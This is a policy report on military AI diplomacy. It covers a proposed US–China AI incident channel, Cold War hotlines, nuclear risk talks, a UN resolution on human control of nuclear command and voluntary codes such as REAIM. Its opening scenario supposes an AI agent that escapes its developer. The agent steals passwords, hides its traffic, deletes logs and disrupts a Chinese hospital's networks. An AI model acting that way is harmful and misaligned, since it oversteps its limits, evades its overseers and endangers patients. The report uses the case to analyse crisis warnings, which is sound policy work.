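They would expect to find the same things after a deliberate attack, since state hackers also steal passwords, route their traffic through other countries and delete logs. They couldn't tell from the damage either, because a hostile government might choose a hospital to cause panic, while an agent might choose it because its servers were badly protected. The best evidence that this was an accident is the agent's instructions and the record of the training run, which are all in California.

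The Straits Times quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees a hotline as a step in the right direction for cases like this. But he says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". Each side also starts out suspicious. Bessent has said that attackers are already using Chinese models in cyberattacks, and Chinese officials are unlikely to view American models more favorably.

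A good warning would include the time the company lost control of the agent, the addresses the agent is using, and instructions for locking it out. The hospital can test this information immediately. If the instructions work, the wards get their laboratory results back, whatever Beijing thinks of American motives. The warning would also include the claim that nobody intended the attack, which the hospital can't test.

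Beijing might disbelieve that claim because an attacker could send the same message. Suppose Chinese officials initially consider attack and accident equally likely. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of real accidents and a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. A warning should then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 27%, but most leaders would still be alarmed by a 27% chance that a rival had deliberately attacked a hospital.

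A channel can also be dangerous. On the same assumptions, if no warning arrives, the officials should raise their estimate to about 78%, because they expected to hear about an accident. But the company may not have noticed the accident yet. If American companies were so slow to detect accidents that Washington could warn of only 40% in time, and the Chinese officials knew this, a warning would lower their estimate only to 43% and silence would raise it only to 54%, so the channel would hardly matter. The danger is greatest when Beijing expects prompt warnings but an American company takes a week to find out what its agent did.

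Now suppose the agent gets into a network that a Chinese missile brigade uses to move its launchers. The brigade's commanders would know that it makes sense to disrupt such a network before a strike. They would have less time than the hospital to investigate and more reason to assume the worst. They would also be reluctant to tell the Americans which network had failed, since that would confirm a weakness, and American technicians could do less to help without knowing.

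Sisson's advice to bring in the leaders quickly makes sense here, because a president can stake his reputation on an explanation in a way that a duty officer can't. But he would know only what the company had told his staff, and he would have to convince Xi that the agent belonged to a company and not to the American military's hackers. The agent's full records would probably be the most persuasive proof, but Washington would hesitate to hand them over because they might expose the model's abilities and the software flaws it had exploited.

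### How earlier lines were used

Berkowitz notes that some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the Moscow–Washington hotline set up in 1963. The hotline carried text rather than speech, over a pair of teletype links, which gave the leaders time to think and spared them from relying on an interpreter's instant choice of words.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president.

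Much like Johnson's message, an AI warning would have to explain an action that the other side could take for an attack. But Johnson had an advantage that an AI laboratory wouldn't have, because Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and Moscow had some chance of seeing where the aircraft went.

The hotline also carried claims the recipient didn't believe. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev answered President Jimmy Carter's protest by claiming that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter publicly called the reply untruthful. Both governments kept the line, which suggests that two governments can keep a channel after one lies over it if both still expect to need it.

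The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 worked more through habit than through emergency messages. It barred American and Soviet captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and it gave them signals to show what they were about to do. When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés, without involving their countries' leaders. The navies also reviewed incidents every year, and they kept doing so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped.

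An AI equivalent would have engineers from both countries review past accidents and compare what each side saw. The experts VOA interviewed suggested something similar for the first round of the dialogue, saying that an exchange of information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to call it a success.

China and the United States have had crisis lines for almost thirty years, but these have worked less well. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a direct telephone link in 1997, and a line between senior defence officials followed in 2008. The defence line allows 48 hours for a response, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried by the Dominican Republic Post. If a response had taken 48 hours, the hospital in Wuhan would have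 had to deal with the crisis on its own in the meantime.

The best-known failure came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined, and China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Better equipment would not have helped, because the telephone line was working.

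The balloon is also a small example of an explanation that wasn't believed. China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course by the wind, while Washington called it a surveillance craft. Months later the Pentagon assessed that the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States. That doesn't make the Chinese account true, since a spy balloon can drift off course too. But China offered its explanation only after Americans had seen the balloon overhead, and by then the explanation sounded like an excuse.

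These cases suggest that the channel should deliver written notices automatically and make conversation optional. A leader can refuse a call as a political gesture, and Beijing seems to value that option. But an office loses nothing by reading a list of addresses and instructions for blocking them. Sending the notice before the victim goes public would also help.

### Seat belts for speeding drivers

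Chinese officers and scholars have long objected on principle to crisis lines, comparing them to seat belts for drivers who speed. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and they argue that if a telephone call can contain an accident, the patrols become safer and Washington has less reason to stop them. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

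Austin said at the same conference that talks were a necessity and not a reward. The American position is also that the patrols are lawful, that they will continue with or without a crisis line, and that a collision would endanger both countries. The record mostly supports the claim that the patrols will continue either way, because the United States has patrolled near China for decades with crisis lines that barely worked.

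The objection could still be right in principle. But if a working line halved the chance that an encounter turns into a crisis, dangerous encounters would have to more than double for the line to make things worse overall. That seems unlikely for patrols, which depend on budgets and available ships.

Beijing may be refusing calls partly to preserve its leverage, even though the refusal also puts China at risk. Fear of an accident is one of the few things that might persuade Washington to patrol less, and a reliable crisis line would reduce that fear. The American reply does not address this part of the Chinese reasoning.

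The objection applies differently to AI. The agents that caused alarm in the summer of 2026 were American, so at first China would probably receive more warnings than it sent. That makes the channel more attractive to Beijing than a telephone line about patrols. But a Chinese critic could fairly say that American companies would keep training dangerous agents and treat a warning as a substitute for containing them. The number of escaped agents can also double much more easily than the number of warships.

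This worry also has a military version, in which either country could deliberately plant an agent in the other's networks and call it an accident when someone found it. The two governments could partly guard against this by agreeing that whoever reports an accident must immediately withdraw the agent, reveal how it got in and explain how to remove what it left behind. A spy agency that lied would then lose the access it had worked for, while a company that had really lost control of its agent would have little reason to refuse.

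If that rule cut the share of deliberate attacks accompanied by a false warning from 30% to 5%, a warning in the hospital case would lower the officials' estimate of an attack from 50% to about 6%, instead of to 27%. But an agency with a second way in could still lie and keep its access, and the Americans would have to reveal some technical secrets with every truthful warning.

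## Russia and the talks among the nuclear powers

The AI dialogue, the incident channel and the understanding that Bessent described involve only the United States and China. Russia is not part of any of them, although it has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, about as many as the United States and roughly eight times as many as China. But Russia has a much longer record than China of talking to the United States about nuclear accidents. The Russian and US governments have let many of their arrangements for doing so lapse since 2022, but some of those that remain could be useful for AI.

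### The dialogue of 2021

Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and agreed to start a Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for future arms control. Wendy Sherman, the American deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, held rounds of talks there in July and September. In the second round they agreed to form two working groups. The group on "principles and objectives for future arms control" would presumably have discussed what should follow New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects" had a vaguer subject that could include missile defence, long-range conventional missiles, cyberattacks and weapons in space.

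AI would have fitted into the second group. The joint statement from September doesn't name AI or any other technology, and the talks were confidential. One obvious way to raise AI was to discuss Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Public estimates of its speed vary a lot, but at 100 kilometres an hour it would take about four days to travel 10,000 kilometres. Most radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a government that changed its mind after launch might be unable to recall it. The launch order would satisfy a pledge like the one made in Lima, whatever the torpedo's software did afterwards.

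The dialogue ended before it could settle such questions. Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, and when Sherman and Ryabkov met again in January 2022, they mainly discussed Moscow's demands about NATO. Washington suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded on 24 February. It later offered to discuss nuclear arms separately from the war, but in January 2024 Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, rejected the offer because the United States was supporting Ukraine. Six months later, China gave a similar reason for withholding talks, citing Taiwan. Both governments seem to have thought that Washington wanted nuclear talks more than they did, and that refusing them would give them leverage.

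### What went with New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also gave each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, along with regular exchanges of data. The pandemic halted the inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he said Russia would respect the limits, and the United States then withheld its own data. The legal limits ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, by which time most of the checking had been gone for three years. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article, says the expiry left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in half a century.

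New START had no rules on AI, but its end gives both countries more reason to use AI. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile. Without them, analysts have to infer the number from satellite images and other intelligence, which AI software is good at sorting through. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, and from hiding its forces from them in ways that impeded verification. Those bans ended with the treaty. If one side starts jamming or deceiving the other's satellites, software trained on clean images could produce wrong results with high confidence.

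According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and Russia still carry out a range of measures from the Cold War to reduce nuclear risks, including the risk reduction centres. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to reassure Russia that American forces were not going on alert against it.

Perhaps the most relevant text for AI is the 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. In it, Washington and Moscow promised to maintain their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, and to improve them as each thought necessary. They also promised to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. That duty applies whatever kind of software the warning systems use,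 including machine learning. If Russian warning software reported missiles that radar couldn't find, the agreement would give Moscow a reason to ask Washington about them before doing anything else.

The agreement leaves each government to judge its own safeguards, and it can't force a frightened leader to call the other side. But it is a treaty, and unlike the Lima sentence, it covers warning as well as launch. China has almost no agreements of this kind with the United States, and it has far fewer with Russia than the United States does.

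### The five recognised powers

Officials from the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have met regularly since a conference in London in 2009, and the countries take turns coordinating the meetings. The officials compare nuclear doctrines and discuss ways to reduce risk, and China led their work on a glossary of nuclear terms. The meetings continued at working level after Russia invaded Ukraine, when American and Russian officials had few other places to discuss nuclear weapons.

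A glossary, though a modest achievement, would help AI diplomacy because the five powers share no definition of "nuclear command and control" or "human control". They could work on definitions without discussing how many warheads each has.

Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 paper that presented the formula as a responsible practice for nuclear-weapon states. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said that a similar statement from China and Russia would be very welcome among the five. China made a narrower statement that November, with the United States alone. The General Assembly resolution of December 2025 on AI in nuclear command cites the Chinese–American affirmation and a separate one by France and Britain. It cites none by all five, and its sponsors would very probably have cited one if it existed.

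The narrowest text the five powers could adopt is probably the sentence that China and the United States agreed on in Lima. Britain and France already promise more than that. Russia would have to move furthest, since it speaks only of a "decisive role" for people. The war makes agreement harder, because Britain and France are arming Ukraine and Russia has little wish to give them a diplomatic success.

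The treaty's members also hold a Review Conference, usually every five years. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, so any member can block it. The conference held in New York in April and May 2026 ended without agreement, according to Jiji Press (2026), as had those of 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the members disagreed about a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied. Neither dispute concerned software.

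Because the 2026 conference failed, its draft text has no standing, including any language on AI. The documents that governments submitted on their own behalf remain on record, including the American and Russian reports. But the two countries did not have to reconcile their wording on human control, as a final document would have required.

### The General Assembly's resolution

In 2025, Mexico took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It began consulting other governments in July and presented a draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, on 30 October. The Mexican delegate told the committee that the text proposed no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing, according to the United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December.

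The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly acts:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and state that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. They should also tell relevant forums how they are doing it, as far as national security allows.
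3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first paragraph is much broader than the Lima sentence because it applies to the whole command system, not only to the leader's decision. However, the Assembly didn't define "control and oversight", and "demands" is a strong verb for a body that can only recommend. The second paragraph may also miss four of the nine nuclear-armed countries (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), because "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

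The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France explained the vote on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) says the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeats the three countries' commitment to human control over all actions critical to a nuclear decision. The complaint is partly fair. The preamble mentions opportunities to use AI in verifying disarmament and reducing risk, but doesn't mention that better software might catch a false alarm.

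Even so, that seems a weak reason to vote against the text rather than abstain. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The wording may also have mattered, because the three countries promise human control over "critical" actions, while the Assembly demanded it over entire systems. A government that wants to automate part of its warning network can more easily argue that the part isn't critical than that it isn't in the system.

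The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. In the same session, the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the matter until the five nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. The argument has some merit, because only those states know how their systems work. But the five had been meeting for 16 years by then, and Russia could have raised the matter at any of those meetings. Its argument would also allow any one of the five to keep the subject from the Assembly indefinitely by declining to discuss it.

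China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers, according to Mennesson and Harjani, but China abstained instead of voting against. The preamble takes note of the Lima pledge and urges other states to make similar declarations, so a vote against by China might have looked like a retreat from the pledge. A vote against by the United States might have looked the same, but it still voted against.

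Pakistan had two objections of its own, that the resolution left out risks from AI beyond nuclear command systems and that it ignored how much states differ in managing those systems and in what they disclose. The first is a good objection, because Pakistan's alarm in May 2025 was about India's conventional cruise missiles, which the resolution doesn't cover. The second is probably about secrecy, which matters more to a country with a small arsenal.

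North Korea objects to the whole effort. While explaining its votes on other resolutions, its delegate told the committee that no resolution should open its status as a nuclear power to discussion. India is closer to the resolution than its abstention suggests. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the committee in October 2026 that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. His statement goes about as far as what China and the United States said in Lima, but much less far than what the Assembly demanded.

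Mennesson and Harjani call the resolution "a key platform" for further talks, which seems generous, since Mexico won votes partly by promising that the resolution would set up nothing new. The second paragraph is potentially more useful because it calls for each state to publish a policy that others can read and quote. The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution, but within six months each described the human role in its nuclear forces in its report to the Review Conference. The resolution probably wasn't the main reason, as the American wording goes back to 2022. Russia's report also falls short of the request, since it doesn't rule out a system that starts the process by itself.

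States that have renounced nuclear weapons are still urging the nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under full human control. The 75 members of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons made that call at its first review conference in early December 2026, ETV Bharat (2026) reported. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### What Moscow and Beijing say together

Putin visited Beijing on 20 May 2026, five days after Trump left. He and Xi issued a declaration on a "multipolar world" and a statement on strengthening their partnership, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin and Xi Jinping hold warm meeting in Beijing* (2026). Gulf Today (2026) reported that their plans for cooperation ranged from AI to protecting tigers, leopards and pandas. They used sharper language about American missile defence, saying that Trump's planned system of interceptors on the ground and in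 space threatened global strategic stability. They had made the same complaint in a joint statement in Moscow in May 2025.

The complaint about missile defence is connected with AI. Suppose a country has 100 long-range missiles and its rival has interceptors that can stop 20. The interceptors hardly matter if all 100 missiles are fired. But if better sensors and software let the rival find and destroy 80 of them first, the same interceptors could stop the rest. Interceptors miss and attacks go wrong, so no sensible planner would count on this, but a planner on the other side might still fear it and see a missile shield and AI that tracks mobile launchers as parts of a single threat. Moscow and Beijing are therefore unlikely to think that a pledge about who decides to launch nuclear weapons addresses their main worry.

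China and Russia have diverged on human control itself. China accepted the Lima sentence although Russia had resisted such language elsewhere, and a year later they voted differently on the Assembly's resolution. Their partnership is close, but Beijing seems willing to depart from Moscow's position on this subject when that helps its relations with Washington.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met together for a little over an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders in that format. They issued a four-point "Declaration toward Peace" (Anews, *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won*, 2026). They favoured reforming the United Nations, promised to supply more refined fuel, and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its authority. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought"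 and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The three governments published versions of the declaration that differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). The declaration is therefore an agreed text, unlike the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day.

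The four-point text does not mention AI. Newsbomb (2026), a Greek news site, published a full translation and noted the omission. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but none of the four points includes this. The report may have mixed in details from Trump's separate meeting with Xi that day, where the two discussed AI.

The sentence on nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan, who used it in his State of the Union address in 1984 and agreed on it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva the following year. Biden and Putin repeated it in June 2021. All five recognised nuclear powers did so in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The table compares the five powers' statement, which the Russian state news agency TASS (2022) published in full, with the one from Shenzhen.

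| Subject | Five powers, January 2022 | Three powers, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cannot be won and must never be fought | The same |
| Unauthorised or unintended use | Each state intends to maintain and strengthen its safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Targeting | Weapons not aimed at one another or any other state | Not mentioned |
| Treaty duty to pursue disarmament | Reaffirmed | Not mentioned |
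| Further talks | Constructive dialogue on one another's security concerns | Dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation, with no date |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The line on unintended use in the 2022 statement matters most for AI, because it would cover a launch caused by faulty software even though the statement doesn't mention AI. The Shenzhen declaration has no such line. This omission doesn't mean the three governments have abandoned the idea, since a four-point text that also covers diesel was bound to leave things out. But the 2022 statement is the better starting point for anyone who wants to add AI.

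The Shenzhen text adds a promise of nuclear talks among these three countries, which China had long avoided. China had discussed nuclear risks with the rest of the five and, until 2024, with Washington alone. In an analysis relayed by Lebanon24 (2026), the American site Responsible Statecraft considers Beijing's willingness to join a dedicated three-way dialogue the main result of the summit.

The promise is loose. The leaders set no date or agenda, and Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, but the declaration doesn't include the mechanism.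 Wang Yi said only that officials would keep coordinating.

### Six hundred warheads against five thousand

Trump has called for "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China to replace New START, according to Daily Sabah. China says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. It has a little over 600 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each. If all three cut their arsenals by a tenth, China would give up about 60 warheads and still face two countries with at least 4,500 each. An equal ceiling at China's present level would require the other two to scrap almost nine-tenths of their warheads, which neither will do.

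The American case rests on the growth of China's arsenal, which has more than doubled in five years and has been adding about 100 warheads a year, according to Eurasia Review. At that rate, China would need more than 40 years to reach 5,000, so it won't catch up soon. But American planners have to deter Russia and China at the same time, and they don't want to accept a ceiling while one of the two keeps building. Russia has long said that any new agreement that goes beyond Washington and Moscow must also count the British and French arsenals. Each demand is reasonable from the point of view of the country making it, but together they make an early treaty on numbers very unlikely.

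Talks about risk avoid most of this, because a country can give notice of a missile test without revealing how many missiles it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks a three-way agreement on such notices is among the more feasible first steps. The United States and Russia already have a two-way agreement, as do Russia and China. China has resisted calls to join new agreements, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

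Launch notices would also help warning software, which might otherwise have to classify an unexpected plume without context. The notices work only if they reach the warning crews. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time in an alert. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. A Chinese risk reduction centre, which the Council also suggests, would help only if it had a direct line to China's warning officers.

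The Council's most ambitious idea is a voluntary version of New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could therefore accept the same ceiling as the United States and Russia without giving anything up. Washington might object because the limit would leave China free to keep building for years.

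Such a dialogue could take up AI by starting with the statement Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Putin would be the only one of the three leaders who had to accept something new, and Russia could no longer object that the nuclear powers hadn't discussed it first.

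## Voluntary codes: the US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Most governments are not part of the talks between Washington, Beijing and Moscow. Many have instead endorsed voluntary codes, which are political commitments that list good practices for military AI. The main ones are a declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and the texts of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits, also in 2023.

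A voluntary code is meant to work through habit. One government, or a small group, drafts a text and invites others to endorse it. Officials from the endorsing states then meet in working groups to compare how they are carrying it out. If the meetings continue for long enough, the states' armed forces come to expect the same conduct from one another. A government that skips its safety tests then has to explain itself to allies, who may not want its weapons on their network. Collecting endorsements is easier than organising the years of meetings that must follow.

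### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023. It then revised the text, reportedly dropping a sentence on nuclear weapons, and announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed it. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the final version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration.

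The declaration has ten measures, which apply to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. The main ones are:

- Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences.
- States should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure that they use AI in line with international law.
- The people who use a system, or approve its use, should understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias.
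- Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and states should test it for those uses throughout its life.
- States should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

Another measure calls for development methods and data that defence personnel can audit. Steene and Jenks explain that these personnel are each state's own, so the declaration gives outsiders no right to inspect either.

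The measures are phrased as what states "should" do, but the commitments that follow are firmer. Endorsing states "will" implement the measures, release "appropriate information" about how they are doing it, and keep talking to one another.

The declaration gained endorsements quickly, reaching 47 by late November, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) put the total at 51 by January and quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, as saying that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects".

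The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, in person or online, according to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military*. One more state endorsed the declaration during the meeting, bringing the total to 54. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, among others, described the policies they were writing to implement the declaration. Pentagon staff presented their responsible AI toolkit, which was already public and available for other defence ministries to copy.

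The plenary also launched three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance (gathering evidence that a system does what it is supposed to do). Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair the groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

Washington had promised a regular dialogue, but the Biden administration held no second plenary. According to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026), all work on the declaration paused when the administration changed in early 2025.

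### Idle, but not withdrawn

The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn from the declaration, but it doesn't seem to be using it. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (October 2025) claimed that the country sets the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" but did not mention the declaration.

At the same UN session, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI. In explaining its vote, it cited the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy and ethical principles as evidence of American leadership, and said it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". It did not mention the declaration, which was the obvious example of such engagement because the United States wrote it and more than 50 other states endorsed it. The omission suggests that the administration doesn't value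 the declaration, or perhaps just that nobody in Washington is working on it any more.

American practice may still follow some of the measures. Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. According to Fudan University, Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, sees considerable continuity with Biden's rules in how the memorandum assigns responsibility within the chain of command. The two administrations differ more over testing, where Biden's emphasised the role of civilian institutions.

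Even if the Pentagon were following every measure, the declaration would not be working as a code, because the endorsing states have stopped exchanging information under it. They would have plenty to discuss, including the agreements that the White House says the Pentagon announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The other four chairs could in principle have continued the exchanges without the United States, but there is no sign that they did.

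### Three summits, three texts

The REAIM summits have lasted longer than the declaration, partly because they don't depend on one government. The table shows the status of each text. The number for the declaration dates from the 2024 plenary, and the numbers for the summits come from Harjani.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Nearly 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Outside |
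| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Endorsed | Outside | Outside |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Outside | Outside |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The Hague text was the most general. It had nearly two dozen points, according to WebJosh's *REAIM summit*, one of which affirmed that states should collect, use and delete data for military AI lawfully. India, Brazil and South Africa did not sign. Some later news reports say China didn't either, but *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, counts both China and the United States among the endorsers.

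Ninety-six countries sent government representatives to the Seoul summit, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024). The summit's Blueprint for Action has 20 points covering AI's effects on international security, its responsible use by armed forces and future rules. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, judged that the blueprint contained little detail on how states should carry out these points.

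Spain wanted the third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026, to turn the agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*. The summit's text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), is more practical. It recommends risk assessments before deployment, legal reviews of weapons, and records that would let investigators trace what a system did. It also suggests that each government appoint a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and that states consider visiting one another's facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis.

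Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the A Coruña Declaration on the day (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45, though 35 is still the figure most often quoted. Three of the 45, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Just over half belong to NATO, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the list.

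Forty-five countries is still clearly fewer than the roughly 60 in Seoul. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place months late and lost momentum.

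Three summits are too few to separate these causes. But the Seoul text was also more practical than the one from The Hague, and it lost few if any endorsers overall. This suggests that the transatlantic quarrel, or simply the absence of an American signature, reduced support more than the practical detail did.

The text is also much weaker than what the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body set up through the summits, recommended in September 2025. RSIS finds only two of the commission's five core recommendations in the text, on respecting law and ethics and on keeping humans responsible through national policy. The other three were a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

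### Why the great powers stayed out

The United States has not published a specific reason for not signing *Pathways to Action* at A Coruña. Its main objection to AI diplomacy in 2025 was to control by the United Nations, which wouldn't rule out REAIM, since the summits are separate from the UN. But the October 2025 statement also called efforts to control AI through "other global bodies" counterproductive, and American officials may count a summit of 85 states among them. *Pathways to Action* also takes note of the UN resolution that the United States had just voted against. That could have been a reason not to sign, although noting a resolution doesn't amount to supporting it.

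China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but refused to endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of the Blueprint's sentence on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security. The nuclear issue can't be the whole explanation, because China also didn't endorse the A Coruña text, which has no such sentence.

China remained interested in the summits. It sent a delegation to A Coruña under Li Chijiang, a Foreign Ministry arms control official, who explained China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China may have seen no advantage in accepting a list of practices that its main rival had declined. It also discloses little about its forces, so the passages on facility visits and on sharing information about oversight may have put it off. Beijing also prefers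 to make rules on AI at the United Nations, as its delegates told the Americans in Geneva in 2024.

Russia has endorsed none of these texts, and it has little to gain from joining a group that includes Ukraine and most of NATO. The Dutch hosts didn't invite it to the 2023 summit, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the UN that it "attaches great importance" to military uses of AI, but Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, where it can block a decision.

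### What testing would require

Both codes cover testing before deployment. Under the declaration, states should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance". *Pathways to Action* recommends that states also write testing requirements into their procurement rules, certify systems where appropriate, and link each system to the uses they have tested it for.

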